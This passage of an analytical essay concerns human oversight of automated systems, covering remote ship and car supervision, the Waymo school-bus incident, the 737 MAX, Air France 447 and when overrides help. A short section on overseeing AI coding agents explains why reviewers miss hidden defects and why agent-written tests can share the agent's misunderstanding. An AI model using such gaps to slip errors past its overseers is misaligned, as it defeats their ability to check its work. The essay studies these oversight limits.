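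| Measure | Experiments | Average score as automation increased |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The averages fit the lumberjack effect, but results varied widely between experiments. Situation awareness fell with more automation in five of the eleven experiments, did not change in four and rose in two. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) reported one of the two increases, in a thirty-person follow-up by one of the researchers who had found a loss of situation awareness in 1995.

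The trade-off looked much steeper when automation chose what to do as well as analysing information. In six experiments with this kind of automation, the score for performance after a breakdown was −0.90, but only two of the six seem to have measured that performance, which is too few to support a rule. If the result held, it would be important for remote maintenance, because the trade-off would be steeper for a centre that sends orders than for one that sends graphs.

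These results are also hard to apply to hidden errors because the "breakdown" in the table was complete, so people had to do the task by hand. That tests whether they can recover, whereas a monitor first has to notice that the automation is wrong while it is still running. The awareness figures are more relevant, because the researchers counted it as poor awareness when someone followed bad advice without noticing.

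Most participants in earlier studies were students, so Jamieson and Skraaning tested licensed nuclear crews in a full-scale power plant simulator for *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). The crews followed realistic procedures with varying amounts of computer support. With more automation, their situation awareness improved and they handled failures no worse. Jamieson and Skraaning advised designers to be cautious about applying results from simple tasks to complex work.

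Wickens and colleagues replied that the simulator study was not a proper test. The crews had to handle a valve that would not close, but the computer that guided them through the procedure kept working correctly, and a working aid may well help a crew find a stuck valve. They also objected that in the awareness test, crews had to say which plant readings were important, not what the readings currently were. With only eight crews in each condition, the study could easily have missed a real effect.

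The objection about the valve is a good one, and it is decisive for hidden errors. The study gives some reason to think that experts can stay well informed about a plant while software does more of the work. But the software was never wrong during the study, so we can't tell from it whether the experts would have noticed an error.

Wickens and colleagues also object that Jamieson and Skraaning should have given more weight to the crews' reports of feeling more out of the loop as automation increased. This objection is weaker, because people are poor judges of their own awareness. Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, reports that across 37 studies, people's ratings of their own awareness were only very weakly related to their results on objective tests of it.

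An operator who has lost track but still feels well informed has no reason to slow down and look for more information. Endsley cites a survey of Tesla drivers in which 46% believed that the Autopilot driver-assistance system improved their situation awareness, while 45% reported that it made them more complacent. Both answers could be accurate, since a driver who is not steering can look around more but may also stop doing so.

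Evidence from partly automated cars is also inconclusive. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports that some earlier studies found an unhealthy level of mental workload, while others found about the same level as in manual driving.

Accident records offer some support from outside the laboratory. Endsley cites a count of 26 accidents at major airlines between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots had serious trouble understanding what the automation was doing. However, these pilots were in the cockpit, not monitoring remotely, and the count leaves out flights on which a pilot noticed the problem and fixed it.

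### One person, several ships

In nearly all of this research, the operator was beside the controls. Remote operation also tempts companies to have one person watch several machines. Haagensen's company already does this with its uncrewed vessels.

Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024), in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, tested remote monitoring with 32 people, including professional navigators and video game players. Each person supervised one or three simulated autonomous ferries from a control centre on land, watching passively for five or 30 minutes before a critical event. In one scenario the automation detected the event and handed over control. In the other it gave no warning, and the participant had to detect the event and take over.

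People who supervised three vessels did worse than those who supervised one. Performance also fell when they had less time to respond or no decision-support software. The longer watch affected their boredom but had only a minor effect on their performance, which fits the 1993 finding that people monitor fairly well when they have nothing else to do.

The experiment had few participants for the five factors it varied. With two settings each, the factors give 32 combinations, or about one participant per combination. The experiment can show that three vessels are harder to monitor than one, but it can hardly show whether three are especially dangerous after a long watch.

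Surprisingly, neither the navigators nor the gamers performed better. *Here's why seafarers have little confidence in autonomous ships* (Norwegian SciTech News, 2026) reports that Norwegian ship officers worry a good deal about losing their skills and becoming dependent on the technology. This result might seem to suggest that those skills hardly matter. Another reading is that navigators have little chance to use their experience in a simulated control room, because knowing how a ship feels when it is about to go wrong doesn't help when the ship is a picture on a screen.

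Operators who watch several vessels can also attribute information about one vessel to another, which Man and Persson describe as "carryover effects". An engineer with a single gearbox can't make this mistake, though she can still misread the gearbox.

Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation models on the bridge*, know of no published demonstration that one person can supervise several vessels robustly and with acceptable performance in realistic conditions. They say most centres still assign one operator to each vessel. Companies may have good unpublished evidence, but they clearly stand to benefit if such supervision works.

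Even with one ship, a person who has not been following events needs time to catch up. Wróbel, Formela and colleagues (2025), in *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, surveyed 47 ship's masters about being called to the bridge by a junior officer. On average, they said they needed 2.9 minutes in an emergency and 6.1 minutes in routine circumstances to get there and understand the situation well enough to decide. A few said they needed as long as ten minutes even in an emergency. More experienced masters did not report shorter times.

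These times come from the memories of a small group of volunteers on conventional ships, and they include the walk to the bridge. A remote operator already at her desk would not have to make that walk, but if she took over an uncrewed ship, she would have no officer to explain why he was worried. She would have only the alarms and messages, at least at first. When the masters recalled their most stressful call, 27 of 37 said that the officer's handover had been effective, but only 18 said the same of the bridge's alarms and messages.

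The masters' response time began when somebody called them. If nobody is watching a ship properly, that call may never come. Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025) reviewed research on autonomous ships and found that unsafe human actions were concentrated in handovers and emergencies, when someone already knows there is a problem. Errors that nobody notices are less likely to appear in such research.

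Remote operators of driverless cars can also struggle when several cars need help at once. In *Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025), 23 people guided simulated driverless cars through roadworks. Between one and four cars needed help at the same time, and participants had two minutes to deal with all of them. They could manage several requests but performed worse as the number rose, and four had already proved very demanding in pilot tests. The study left out transmission delays, which would presumably have made the task harder.

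The cars asked for help and followed whatever path the person gave them, though each kept its own collision avoidance. Neither the cars nor anyone else checked that the path led out of the roadworks.

### People who oversee AI agents

Someone who oversees an AI coding agent usually has the code on her screen and can run it whenever she likes. If physical distance were the main reason people miss errors, she should be good at catching them.

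*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people in this position, on tasks where the agent's work could contain a defect that causes no visible failure. The participants ran tests and inspected outputs, but those who missed a defect never produced the evidence that would have exposed it, and some misread the useful evidence they did produce. Their success at finding defects varied substantially from task to task, but their confidence stayed the same.

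Much like the analyst with the loose accelerometer, they worked hard at checking but looked at the wrong thing. Their steady confidence matches Endsley's finding that people can't tell when their own awareness is low. Checking the wrong thing and misjudging one's own awareness can both happen without a long data link.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found that some professional developers take a similar shortcut by treating test results as a guarantee that an agent's code is correct. This is reasonable if the tests are independent of the code, but an agent that wrote both may have built the same misunderstanding of the task into each, in which case the code will pass. The paper also found that developers do much of their oversight early, by setting limits on the agent and planning the work with it, so a count of the errors they catch at the end would understate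 what they contribute.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs cannot reliably catch agents' errors, and that advance testing cannot cover everything a flexible agent might do. It concludes that people must supervise agents while they run. The premises are plausible, but the conclusion conflicts with the research on attention. A person who watches a fairly steady agent while doing her own work is in the condition where Parasuraman's participants did worst.

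An operator who gives an agent her full attention might as well do much of the work herself. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes the aim of keeping a human in the loop as better performance for less effort overall. It says that people must be able to find unwanted behaviour to get those benefits, but finding it is the part of oversight that takes the effort.

### The school bus in Austin

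*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the National Transportation Safety Board, describes an incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026 in which a remote person introduced an error. In the cases so far, the person's part was failing to catch an error the machine had made.

At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street stopped in the right lane to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a bus displaying these signals. The road has two through lanes in each direction and no central divider. It was daylight, the weather was clear and the road was dry.

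A Waymo Jaguar with nobody inside approached the bus from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed on the bus's side of the road. The Waymo car contacted remote assistance, a service in which a person elsewhere gives an automated vehicle information or advice but does not drive it. It sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"

While the Waymo car waited, another car went past in the lane to its right. Then an agent in Novi, Michigan, more than a thousand miles away, replied "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, without a crash.

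The Safety Board had not yet determined the probable cause when it published this account in March 2026, and the account does not explain the agent's answer. The picture may have been poor, the agent may have been in a hurry, or the agent may have seen a school bus but misjudged whether its signals were active, since the prompt combined both questions. Each explanation would call for a different remedy, so it is too early to blame the agent's distance from the scene.

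Distance looks even less important given that five vehicles besides the Waymo car passed the bus, and their drivers could see the whole scene. Being at the scene clearly did not guarantee the right decision, though some of these drivers may have recognised the bus and passed it anyway, which is a different failing from the agent's.

In Austin, the machine's first decision, to stop, was right, whereas Oldfield and colleagues worry about wrong decisions by machines. The machine was uncertain enough to request a check, and the remote human who checked replaced the right decision with a wrong one. Remote humans are usually there as a safeguard, but when their decision is final, they can also introduce errors.

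If the agent had wrongly said "Yes" about a harmless van, the car would have waited unnecessarily, whereas the wrong "No" sent it past children boarding a bus. The car still drove off on that one answer, even though the agent may well have had a worse view than the car's own sensors.

The exchange would also have made the error hard to notice afterwards. If the car's software treated the answer as correct, then based on that answer the car had not passed anything it was required to stop for. Independent evidence was available because the bus had its own cameras, including some that record vehicles that ignore its stop arms, and the school district had been reporting such incidents since the start of the school year.

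School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report*, a trade magazine article, gives a total of at least 19 incidents in Austin. In December 2025, a month before the incident on East Oltorf Street, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles to update their software. It evidently regarded the earlier incidents as at least partly a software problem, so it would be a mistake to assume that a remote agent caused all of them.

In *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman describes an earlier error, in January 2024, when a Waymo car went through a red light because a remote operator had given it an incorrect command. A moped rider with a green light fell and slid, apparently in reaction to the car. No injuries were reported.

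Koopman, who has worked on the safety of driverless cars at Carnegie Mellon University for more than 25 years, uses the case to attack the industry's claim that remote agents only give advice and that the computer in the car remains responsible for safety. He argues that an agent who decides what colour a traffic light is, or whether a shape on the road is a person, is making a driving decision even without steering the car. The Austin case supports him, because the agent's "No" was formally only information, but the car treated it as permission.

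Some companies' vehicles may check remote agents' advice more strictly before following it, but an outsider would have trouble finding out. Senator Edward Markey asked Waymo and six other companies (Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla and Zoox) about their remote staff. According to School Bus Fleet, he found that only Waymo used agents overseas, and that a substantial share of its agents had no American driving licence. Delays between vehicle and agent varied widely, and each company set its own limit for how long a delay was unsafe.

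Those findings are a reasonable cause for concern, but overseas staffing does not explain the error in the Austin case, because that agent was in Michigan. It would be more useful to know how often agents step in, which all seven companies refused to disclose. Without that figure, nobody outside the companies can work out whether agents give a wrong answer to one request in a hundred or one in a million.

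## The ability to override

A remote agent in Austin used one word to override a car's correct decision to stop. Oldfield and colleagues worry about the opposite case, in which the machine is wrong and a detached operator can neither notice the error nor overrule the machine. But an operator can lose one of these abilities and keep the other. The pilots in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes spent minutes fighting software that pushed the nose down, so they clearly noticed that something was wrong.

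### What an override needs

Suppose the centre ashore tells the ship's engineer to run the gearbox at full power until the next port, and the bearing won't last that long. She can override the order only if four things are true:

- She has the authority. The contract and the chain of command let her refuse, and her refusal stands.
- She has a working means, such as a lever that really does slow the shaft, and it works in the conditions in which she needs it.
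- She knows that the order is wrong, and she knows which lever to pull.
- She has time to act before the bearing fails.

Three out of four is no use to her. A stop button, which some laws now demand, meets only the second requirement.

*Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) sets a similar standard for "meaningful human control", an idea that came out of debates about autonomous weapons. People must understand how a system reaches its decisions and have effective ways to intervene. In the paper's example, a doctor disputes a diagnostic tool's conclusion. The tool must let her change the conclusion, and her version must take effect.

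An operator can override a system without understanding how it decides. An engineer who feels the casing shake can slow the shaft without knowing how a neural network processes vibration data. But she will need that understanding later, when she has to justify the override or explain it to the engineer who relieves her.

### The time condition

Time is the easiest of the four requirements to put into numbers. An override works only if

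time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to transmit + time to take effect < time to harm

In an example with invented figures, an uncrewed cargo ship's software turns it towards a sandbank 180 seconds away. The operator ashore needs 20 seconds to notice the new course, 90 to rule out that the ship is avoiding something she can't see, and 30 to decide what to do. Her command takes 2 seconds to reach the ship, which needs 60 more to turn clear. That makes 20 + 90 + 30 + 2 + 60 = 202 seconds, so the ship runs aground 22 seconds before it would have turned clear. The operator has the authority to override the software, a working link and, by the end, a full understanding of the problem, but she doesn't have enough time to prevent the grounding.

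A faster data link would hardly help, since removing the delay altogether would still leave 200 seconds. A display that showed why the ship had turned might cut the time to understand from 90 seconds to 60, and the total to 172. The owner could also run the ship more slowly near sandbanks, since halving its speed would roughly double the time available to respond.

Even a total of 172 seconds leaves only eight of the 180 to spare. If the operator understands the problem in 60 seconds on a good day but takes 90 on a bad day, she can save the ship only on good days. A designer who checks the condition with average times will therefore approve some overrides that often fail. The 180 seconds also start when the wrong decision takes effect, which may be well before any alarm. The ship's masters who said they needed 2.9 minutes on average to reach the bridge and understand an emergency would have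 used 174 of the 180 seconds before deciding anything.

Maintenance usually allows far more time to override a decision than accidents in which the crew had only seconds. If a bearing has ten days left, the engineer can argue with the centre for two days and still have time to replace it. Her main problem is that she doesn't know she should be arguing. Lessons from those accidents should be applied to ship maintenance with this difference in mind.

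### Three crews and one kind of fault

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted higher and further forward, and in some conditions they tended to push the nose up. If the nose rises too far, air stops flowing smoothly over the wing and the aircraft stalls, losing much of its lift. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. According to *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* (Creedy, 2019), MCAS was meant to make the MAX handle like its predecessors when the nose was too high.

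MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots also move it, using thumb switches that run an electric motor. This is called trimming, and it lets the aircraft hold its attitude without anyone pushing or pulling on the control column. MCAS relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor, a vane that measures the angle at which the air meets the aircraft. It did not compare this sensor's readings with those from a second vane on the other side of the nose.

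The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) describes the pattern that identifies MCAS in the flight data. The autopilot is off and the flaps, the panels that extend from the wings for take-off and landing, are retracted. The stabiliser then moves nose-down at 0.27 degrees a second, for about nine seconds in the Ethiopian case. MCAS stops if a pilot trims the other way, but it can start again five seconds after the pilot releases the trim switch.

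On 28 October 2018, engineers in Denpasar replaced the left sensor on a Lion Air MAX with one that read 21 degrees too high. On the next flight, to Jakarta, MCAS pushed the nose down. The stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, ran throughout. Aviation Safety Network records that after the third nose-down trim, the crew moved two cutout switches, which disconnect the stabiliser's motor. They then flew on to Jakarta and landed.

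The crew's report of the flight's faults left out both the stick shaker and the switches that had worked as an override, and the next crew knew nothing about this override. The investigators listed the omission among the factors that contributed to the crash the next morning, according to findings reproduced by the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives.

The next crew could not have looked it up either, because neither the flight manual nor their training mentioned MCAS. The stick shaker started as Lion Air 610 left the runway on 29 October. About two minutes later the crew raised the flaps, and MCAS trimmed the nose down for ten seconds. Creedy reports that the designers assumed pilots would respond within three seconds. The crew extended the flaps again, which kept MCAS off for a while, and then retracted them.

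MCAS then pushed the nose down 21 times in just over five minutes, and each time the crew trimmed it back up. Meanwhile the first officer was reading the checklist for unreliable airspeed. He had taken 72 seconds from the captain's request to find the checklist and start reading, and it did not lead him to the cutout switches.

The captain then handed control to the first officer without mentioning that he had been trimming against something. The investigators could not tell why. After the next eight seconds of nose-down trim, the first officer trimmed up for only one second. The recording ends a minute after he took over, and all 189 people aboard died.

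Until he handed over control, the captain had been successfully overriding the software with his thumb, though nobody had told him the software existed. This kind of override is hard to hand over because the pilot doesn't know what to warn his colleague about. The Jakarta Post's *Boeing jet design flaw led to Lion Air JT610 crash* (2019) reports that Indonesia's investigators told the victims' families that Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond followed industry guidelines but were still wrong.

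### Ethiopian Airlines 302

After the Lion Air crash, regulators ordered airlines to give pilots Boeing's instructions for dealing with unwanted stabiliser movement. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* notes that they did not require formal training. On 10 March 2019, just after Ethiopian Airlines 302 took off from Addis Ababa, its left sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees while the right one read about 15. The table shows the flight from the first MCAS activation. A stabiliser setting of 4 units is neutral, and lower settings push the nose down.

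| Seconds after MCAS first activates | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | MCAS trims nose-down for nine seconds, taking the stabiliser from 4.6 to 2.1 units |
| 14 | The captain trims up for two seconds, to 2.3 units |
| 22 | MCAS activates again; the captain's trim stops it early |
| 38 | The crew most likely moves the cutout switches, with the stabiliser at 2.3 units |
| 43 | MCAS sends a third command, and the stabiliser does not move |
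| 81 | Airspeed passes the 340-knot limit |
| 107–116 | The first officer tries to trim by hand and reports that it isn't working |
| 191 | The switches are back on; the crew trims up in two short bursts |
| 201 | MCAS activates for about five seconds, taking the stabiliser to 1 unit |
| 224 | The recorders stop |

The switches worked as intended, as the third command shows, but they also disconnected the motor that the pilots needed to undo the earlier nose-down trim. The pilots could then move the stabiliser only by turning a wheel beside their seats, which is connected to it by cables. At high speed, with the nose trimmed far down and both pilots pulling back, the air presses so hard on the tail that the wheel is very difficult to turn. The crew held the nose up with an average pull of 94 pounds. After two and a half minutes they restored the power, presumably to use the motor again. This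 also reactivated MCAS, and the plane crashed, killing all 157 people aboard.

On the previous generation of 737s, one of the two cutout switches disconnected only the automatic trim, so the pilots could still use the motor to trim. On the MAX, either switch disconnected the motor too, so the pilots on this flight could not use the switches to stop the automatic trim without losing the motor.

According to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023), the Ethiopian investigators concluded that MCAS had put the aircraft into an "unrecoverable" dive, and the French and American authorities harshly criticised their report. Aviation Week quotes the American view that "appropriate crew management of the event" under existing procedures would have allowed a recovery.

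The Americans have a point, because the engines stayed at about 94% of their rated fan speed for most of the flight, and slowing down would have made the wheel easier to turn. Before disconnecting the motor, the crew could also have used it to trim the nose up. But they had to think of these steps during a false stall warning, with two different airspeeds on their displays. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau found that the false readings had also left the automatic throttle without valid commands, and that there was no explicit alert about this.

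Both accounts can be true. The crew had 224 seconds until the end of the recording, but much less time in which the cutout switches could save them. At 38 seconds the aircraft was already flying at 332 knots with the nose trimmed well down. The time condition therefore depends on when an override stops working, which may be long before the harm occurs.

Boeing later changed MCAS so that it activates only if both sensors agree, and only once for each false reading. Boeing also made it possible for pilots to override MCAS with the control column, which suggests that the old override was not good enough.

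### Two mistakes about the MAX

Oldfield and colleagues make two mistakes that many other writers have also made. They call MCAS an AI system, and they repeat the claim by Travis, a pilot and software engineer, that the crew could not take manual control because the system was on even when it was off.

*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021) distinguishes conventional software, whose behavior is determined by instructions, from software whose behavior is determined by data. MCAS was conventional software, and an engineer with the specification could have predicted how it would respond to a false reading. Better training data or an explainable model would not have helped. The pilots needed a comparison between the two sensors already on the aircraft and a description of MCAS in the manual.

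Pilots could also override MCAS with the cutout switches, which stopped it on the flight to Jakarta and again over Ethiopia. Travis's claim is partly true, because on earlier 737s pulling back on the column, which pilots would do by instinct, stopped any automatic nose-down trim. Boeing had disabled this feature while MCAS was active, so pilots had to think of using the switches instead.

The corrected account still supports Oldfield and colleagues' general concern. The pilots had the authority to switch the software off, but the Lion Air crew lacked the knowledge, and the Ethiopian crew's means of overriding it stopped working when they most needed it. A regulator who believed that no override existed might have asked Boeing to add a switch, although the aircraft already had two.

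### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at night with 228 people aboard. Ice crystals blocked its airspeed sensors, the readings became inconsistent, and the autopilot disconnected. This returned control to the pilots, and their controls worked, so they had nothing to override.

One pilot pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, slowed and stalled within about a minute. Recovering from a stall requires lowering the nose, but the pilot kept pulling back for most of the descent. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The aircraft hit the Atlantic a little over four minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing everyone aboard. The French investigators found that the crew had never understood that they were in a stall.

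The instruments made this harder to understand. When the measured airspeed fell below 60 knots, the computers treated the angle-of-attack readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. Raising the nose, the wrong action, could therefore silence the warning. The flight director, a display that shows pilots where to steer, also disappeared and reappeared, and at times it showed a command to raise the nose.

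Oldfield and colleagues describe this accident, too, as confusion between an AI system and its operator, but the automation was again conventional. The accident shows better than the MAX that authority alone is of little use. The crew had complete control of the aircraft and four minutes to use it, but they did not know what the aircraft was doing. An operator ashore who is suddenly given control of a ship could be in the same position, with even fewer clues.

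### Three limits on a machine

Oldfield and colleagues give another reason for wanting an override, which applies even when the software works perfectly. They distinguish three limits. The physical limit is where a part breaks. The regulatory limit is set by the rulebook and is usually the most cautious. The engineering limit lies between them, and is how far a skilled operator can push the machine with no damage, or with damage she is prepared to accept.

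An aircraft can remain flyable after loads well beyond those it is required to withstand. In 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet towards the Pacific before the crew regained control. The rules required its structure to withstand 2.5 times the force of gravity without lasting damage and 3.75 times without breaking, but it experienced about five times during the fall. It landed with bent wings and parts of its tail missing, and all 274 people aboard survived.

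Software that enforces the regulatory limit prevents the operator from ever using this reserve. That is sensible in most conditions, but in an emergency the forbidden manoeuvre may be the only one that saves lives. The rulebook covers conditions that somebody foresaw, and Oldfield and colleagues argue that the operator is responsible for the rest. On a submarine taking on water, the engineers may need power from a reactor that they must shut down under the rules.

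Something similar happened to the cruise ship Viking Sky in March 2019, as it crossed an exposed stretch of the Norwegian coast in a storm with more than 1,300 people aboard. Its lubricating oil was low, and the heavy seas moved the oil about so much that the pumps could not draw it properly. The oil pressure fell, and the engines shut down automatically to prevent damage. The ship drifted to within about a ship's length of running aground before the crew restored enough power to hold it off.

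A captain in that position would gladly sacrifice an engine for ten minutes of power, but it is much less clear that she would get ten minutes, because a large diesel engine without oil pressure can destroy itself quickly. The argument depends on the operator knowing where the engineering limit lies. Operators learn a good deal about ordinary strain from experience, but few people have run a ship's engine without oil or put a 747 through five times the force of gravity, and the China Airlines crew did the latter unintentionally.

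The MAX is a poor example of this argument, although Oldfield and colleagues use it as one. Its pilots were trying to climb normally, without exceeding any limit, and the software stopped them because of a false reading. Pilots need an override both when they have to break a good rule and when the software is acting on false data, but a better sensor would prevent the problem only in the second case.

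### Why designers lock operators out

Designers also remove overrides on purpose. An interlock is a device that blocks an action until certain conditions are met. One example is the switch that stops a microwave oven from running with its door open. Flight-envelope protection similarly blocks commands that would stall or overstress an aircraft. Airbus generally makes these limits hard, so a pilot can't exceed them with any amount of force on the stick. Boeing's 777 has soft limits, which a pilot can exceed by applying extra force.

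The argument for such devices is that operators also make mistakes, often in the emergencies for which they want an override. For example, after one engine lost power on the China Airlines flight, the captain left the autopilot on and did not notice the aircraft rolling until it was out of control. Flight-envelope protection might have kept him from applying the five-fold load, but it would probably have stopped the roll that began the fall.

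The A330 on Air France flight 447 normally had protection against stalling. This protection switched off when the airspeed readings failed, because the computers no longer had reliable data. The pilots then stalled the aircraft, which the protection would have prevented a minute earlier, and it crashed into the Atlantic.

Oldfield and colleagues quote Captain Sullenberger, who landed US Airways 1549 on the Hudson, on the need for pilots to have absolute mastery of their aircraft. He was flying an Airbus with hard limits. The American investigators credited him with starting an auxiliary generator early, which kept the flight-control software's stall protection working while he glided down. They also found that the same software had weakened his last attempt to raise the nose before touchdown.

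At Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, operators overrode a safety system that had responded correctly. On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape from the reactor. Emergency pumps started automatically within minutes and began to replace the water. But the gauge on the pressuriser, a tank connected to the reactor, showed a high and rising level, and the operators had been trained never to let that tank fill completely. They turned off one pump and cut back the flow from the other.

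The reactor was in fact losing water through a relief valve that had stuck open. The operators thought the valve had closed because a light in the control room had gone out, but the light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. More than two hours passed before anyone shut a second valve behind it, and about half the core eventually melted. The presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded that it would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on.

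These operators were on site, with full authority, working switches and enough time to act. They also believed they knew what was wrong. A misleading light can make people miss a machine's error, but here it led the operators to correct an error the machine hadn't made. An interlock that kept the pumps running would have saved the core.

An interlock can act wrongly if the reading that triggers it is false, so the accident does not settle the argument in favour of interlocks. MCAS was itself a protective system, and it acted on a false reading. If Boeing had removed the cutout switches to guard against pilot error, the flight to Jakarta would probably have crashed as well.

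### When an override adds safety

An override prevents some errors and causes others, so its value depends on whether it prevents more than it causes. Suppose that software makes 100,000 decisions and gets 100 of them wrong. An operator with an override corrects 80 of those errors in time, but she also wrongly overrides 1% of the 99,900 correct decisions. That adds 999 errors to the 20 she missed, so the total rises from 100 to 1,019.

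To break even, she can wrongly override at most about one in 1,250 correct decisions. Better software makes this limit stricter. If the software gets only ten decisions wrong and she still corrects 80% of them, the limit is about one in 12,500.

This calculation treats all errors as equally harmful, but they seldom are. Suppose the software's errors are missed repairs, and each costs twenty times as much as a needless repair. Her 80 corrections then save as much as 1,600 needless repairs would cost, while her 999 mistakes cause only 999 needless repairs. The override is worth having, even though she is wrong more than nine times out of ten when she uses it.

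Whether an override moves a machine towards or away from a safe state matters at least as much as the operator's skill. An engineer who slows the shaft and opens a healthy gearbox wastes a day. The operators at Three Mile Island used an override to remove a protection, and the agent in Austin used a one-word answer to send a stopped car past children. There is a good case for making overrides towards a safe state easy and overrides away from one much harder. That rule works well for a wind turbine, which can just stop. It is less useful for a ship near rocks or an airliner in flight, where stopping may be the most dangerous choice.

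Where there is no safe state, an operator needs independent evidence to override well, as she does to monitor. An engineer who overrides the centre only when she can feel the casing shake may well be right often enough to justify giving her the ability to override.

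## Out-of-context errors

The engineer who feels the casing shake has information that the centre's software lacks. When the right order depends on such information, the software can work exactly as designed and still make an out-of-context error. This happened when it ordered a new bearing too late for a ship under heavy load.

### Telling it apart from other errors

The supplier should care what kind of error the software made because the remedies differ, even if the distinction may not matter to a crew whose gearbox has just failed.

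| Error | Example on the ship | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor fault | The accelerometer works loose and reads low | A second or better-fixed sensor |
| Random error | Electrical noise makes an occasional reading come out high | Measuring again and averaging |
| Gradual drift | Over three years, a new oil and general wear raise the vibration of healthy gearboxes, and the diagnoses slowly get worse | Retraining on recent data |
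| Misuse | The crew connects the software to a pump, which the manual forbids | Following the manual |
| Out-of-context error | The software applies a full-load standard to a ship at half load | Giving the software the load, or asking someone who knows it |

Repeating a measurement exposes random errors, and a second sensor exposes a faulty one. Neither check exposes an out-of-context error, because the second sensor gives the same reading as the first and the software makes the same wrong diagnosis every time it runs.

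Out-of-context errors can be hard to separate from drift and misuse. Drift is a slow change of context. The speed matters because a supplier who compares diagnoses with repairs every month has a fair chance of noticing drift, whereas a ship's load can halve in a minute. Whether a crew is misusing the software depends on what the supplier told them. A crew that slows down and keeps trusting the software is misusing it if the manual limits it to full load, but not if the manual never mentions load.

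### Unusual inputs and ordinary ones

Sometimes the input itself is unlike the data on which a model was trained. Engineers call this an out-of-distribution input. The National Academies' *Safety in Context* (2025), the record of an American workshop, gives an example from the engineer Missy Cummings. Cruise, General Motors' driverless-car company, expanded in San Francisco without, in her view, training its cars enough on articulated buses, which bend in the middle. She concluded that nobody should assume a system developed for one context will work in another.

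A bending bus looks different from a rigid one, so a detector for unusual inputs has a difference to detect. But what is unusual to a person may not be unusual to a model. In *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, Ryan and McDermid point out that safety engineers describe a system's permitted conditions in human terms, such as road layouts and weather, while the model works on arrays of numbers. Fog may impair a driver more than the model, but an image-recognition network labelled a piece of street art on a building as a bus, which few drivers would do. Ryan and McDermid propose probing a trained model to find out where it works, though they don't know how feasible this is.

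In the other form of the error, the input looks entirely ordinary. Its meaning has changed because of something the system does not measure.

### Four millimetres a second

Engineers often sum up a machine's vibration as one number, the speed at which its casing moves back and forth. Suppose 4 millimetres per second (mm/s) is normal for the ship's gearbox at full load. At half load, the gear teeth press together less hard, so a healthy gearbox vibrates at only 2 mm/s, and 4 mm/s is a sign of damage.

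Call the input x, the unmeasured context c and the correct diagnosis y. The diagnosis depends on both the input and the context, so y = f(x, c), and in this case:

f(4 mm/s, full load) = healthy

f(4 mm/s, half load) = damaged

The model receives only x, so its diagnosis is some function g(x), and g(4) is a single answer. If that answer is "healthy", it is wrong at half load, and if it is "damaged", it is wrong at full load. A bigger network or longer training may change the answer, but the model will still give the same one at both loads.

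Any check on the same input fails for the same reason. The check is also a function of x, so it gives the same result in both cases. For example, a detector for unusual inputs would not flag the reading, because 4 mm/s is among the most common readings on record.

Confidence scores don't reveal these errors either. Suppose that of 100 past readings of 4 mm/s, 95 came from healthy gearboxes at full load and five from damaged ones at half load. The model outputs "healthy" with 95% confidence, which matches the record. Then the owner orders the fleet to run at half load to save fuel. Every reading of 4 mm/s now comes from a damaged gearbox, but the model still outputs "healthy" with 95% confidence and is wrong each time.

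The supplier can solve this problem by measuring the load and making it an input, but the existing input may already contain traces of the load. A single number summarizes a vibration poorly, and the full recording may well differ between full and half load even when the overall level is the same. If the context c can be computed from the input x, then the correct answer depends on x alone, and a good enough model can learn it. Experiments are needed to determine how much a real vibration signal reveals about its context.

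Han, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Role of Operating Conditions for Learning-based Multi-condition Fault Diagnosis*, tested fault diagnosis under changing conditions on a real gearbox driven by a small electric motor. They withheld the speed and load data from the models, on the grounds that such information is typically unavailable in practice. In one set of tests, the speed dropped from 2,000 to 1,500 revolutions a minute and then rose again. One network diagnosed a broken tooth with an average accuracy of 80%, and a version with a retrained final stage reached 95%. In the other set, the load dropped from 20 to 15 newton-metres and rose again, and both versions scored 100%.

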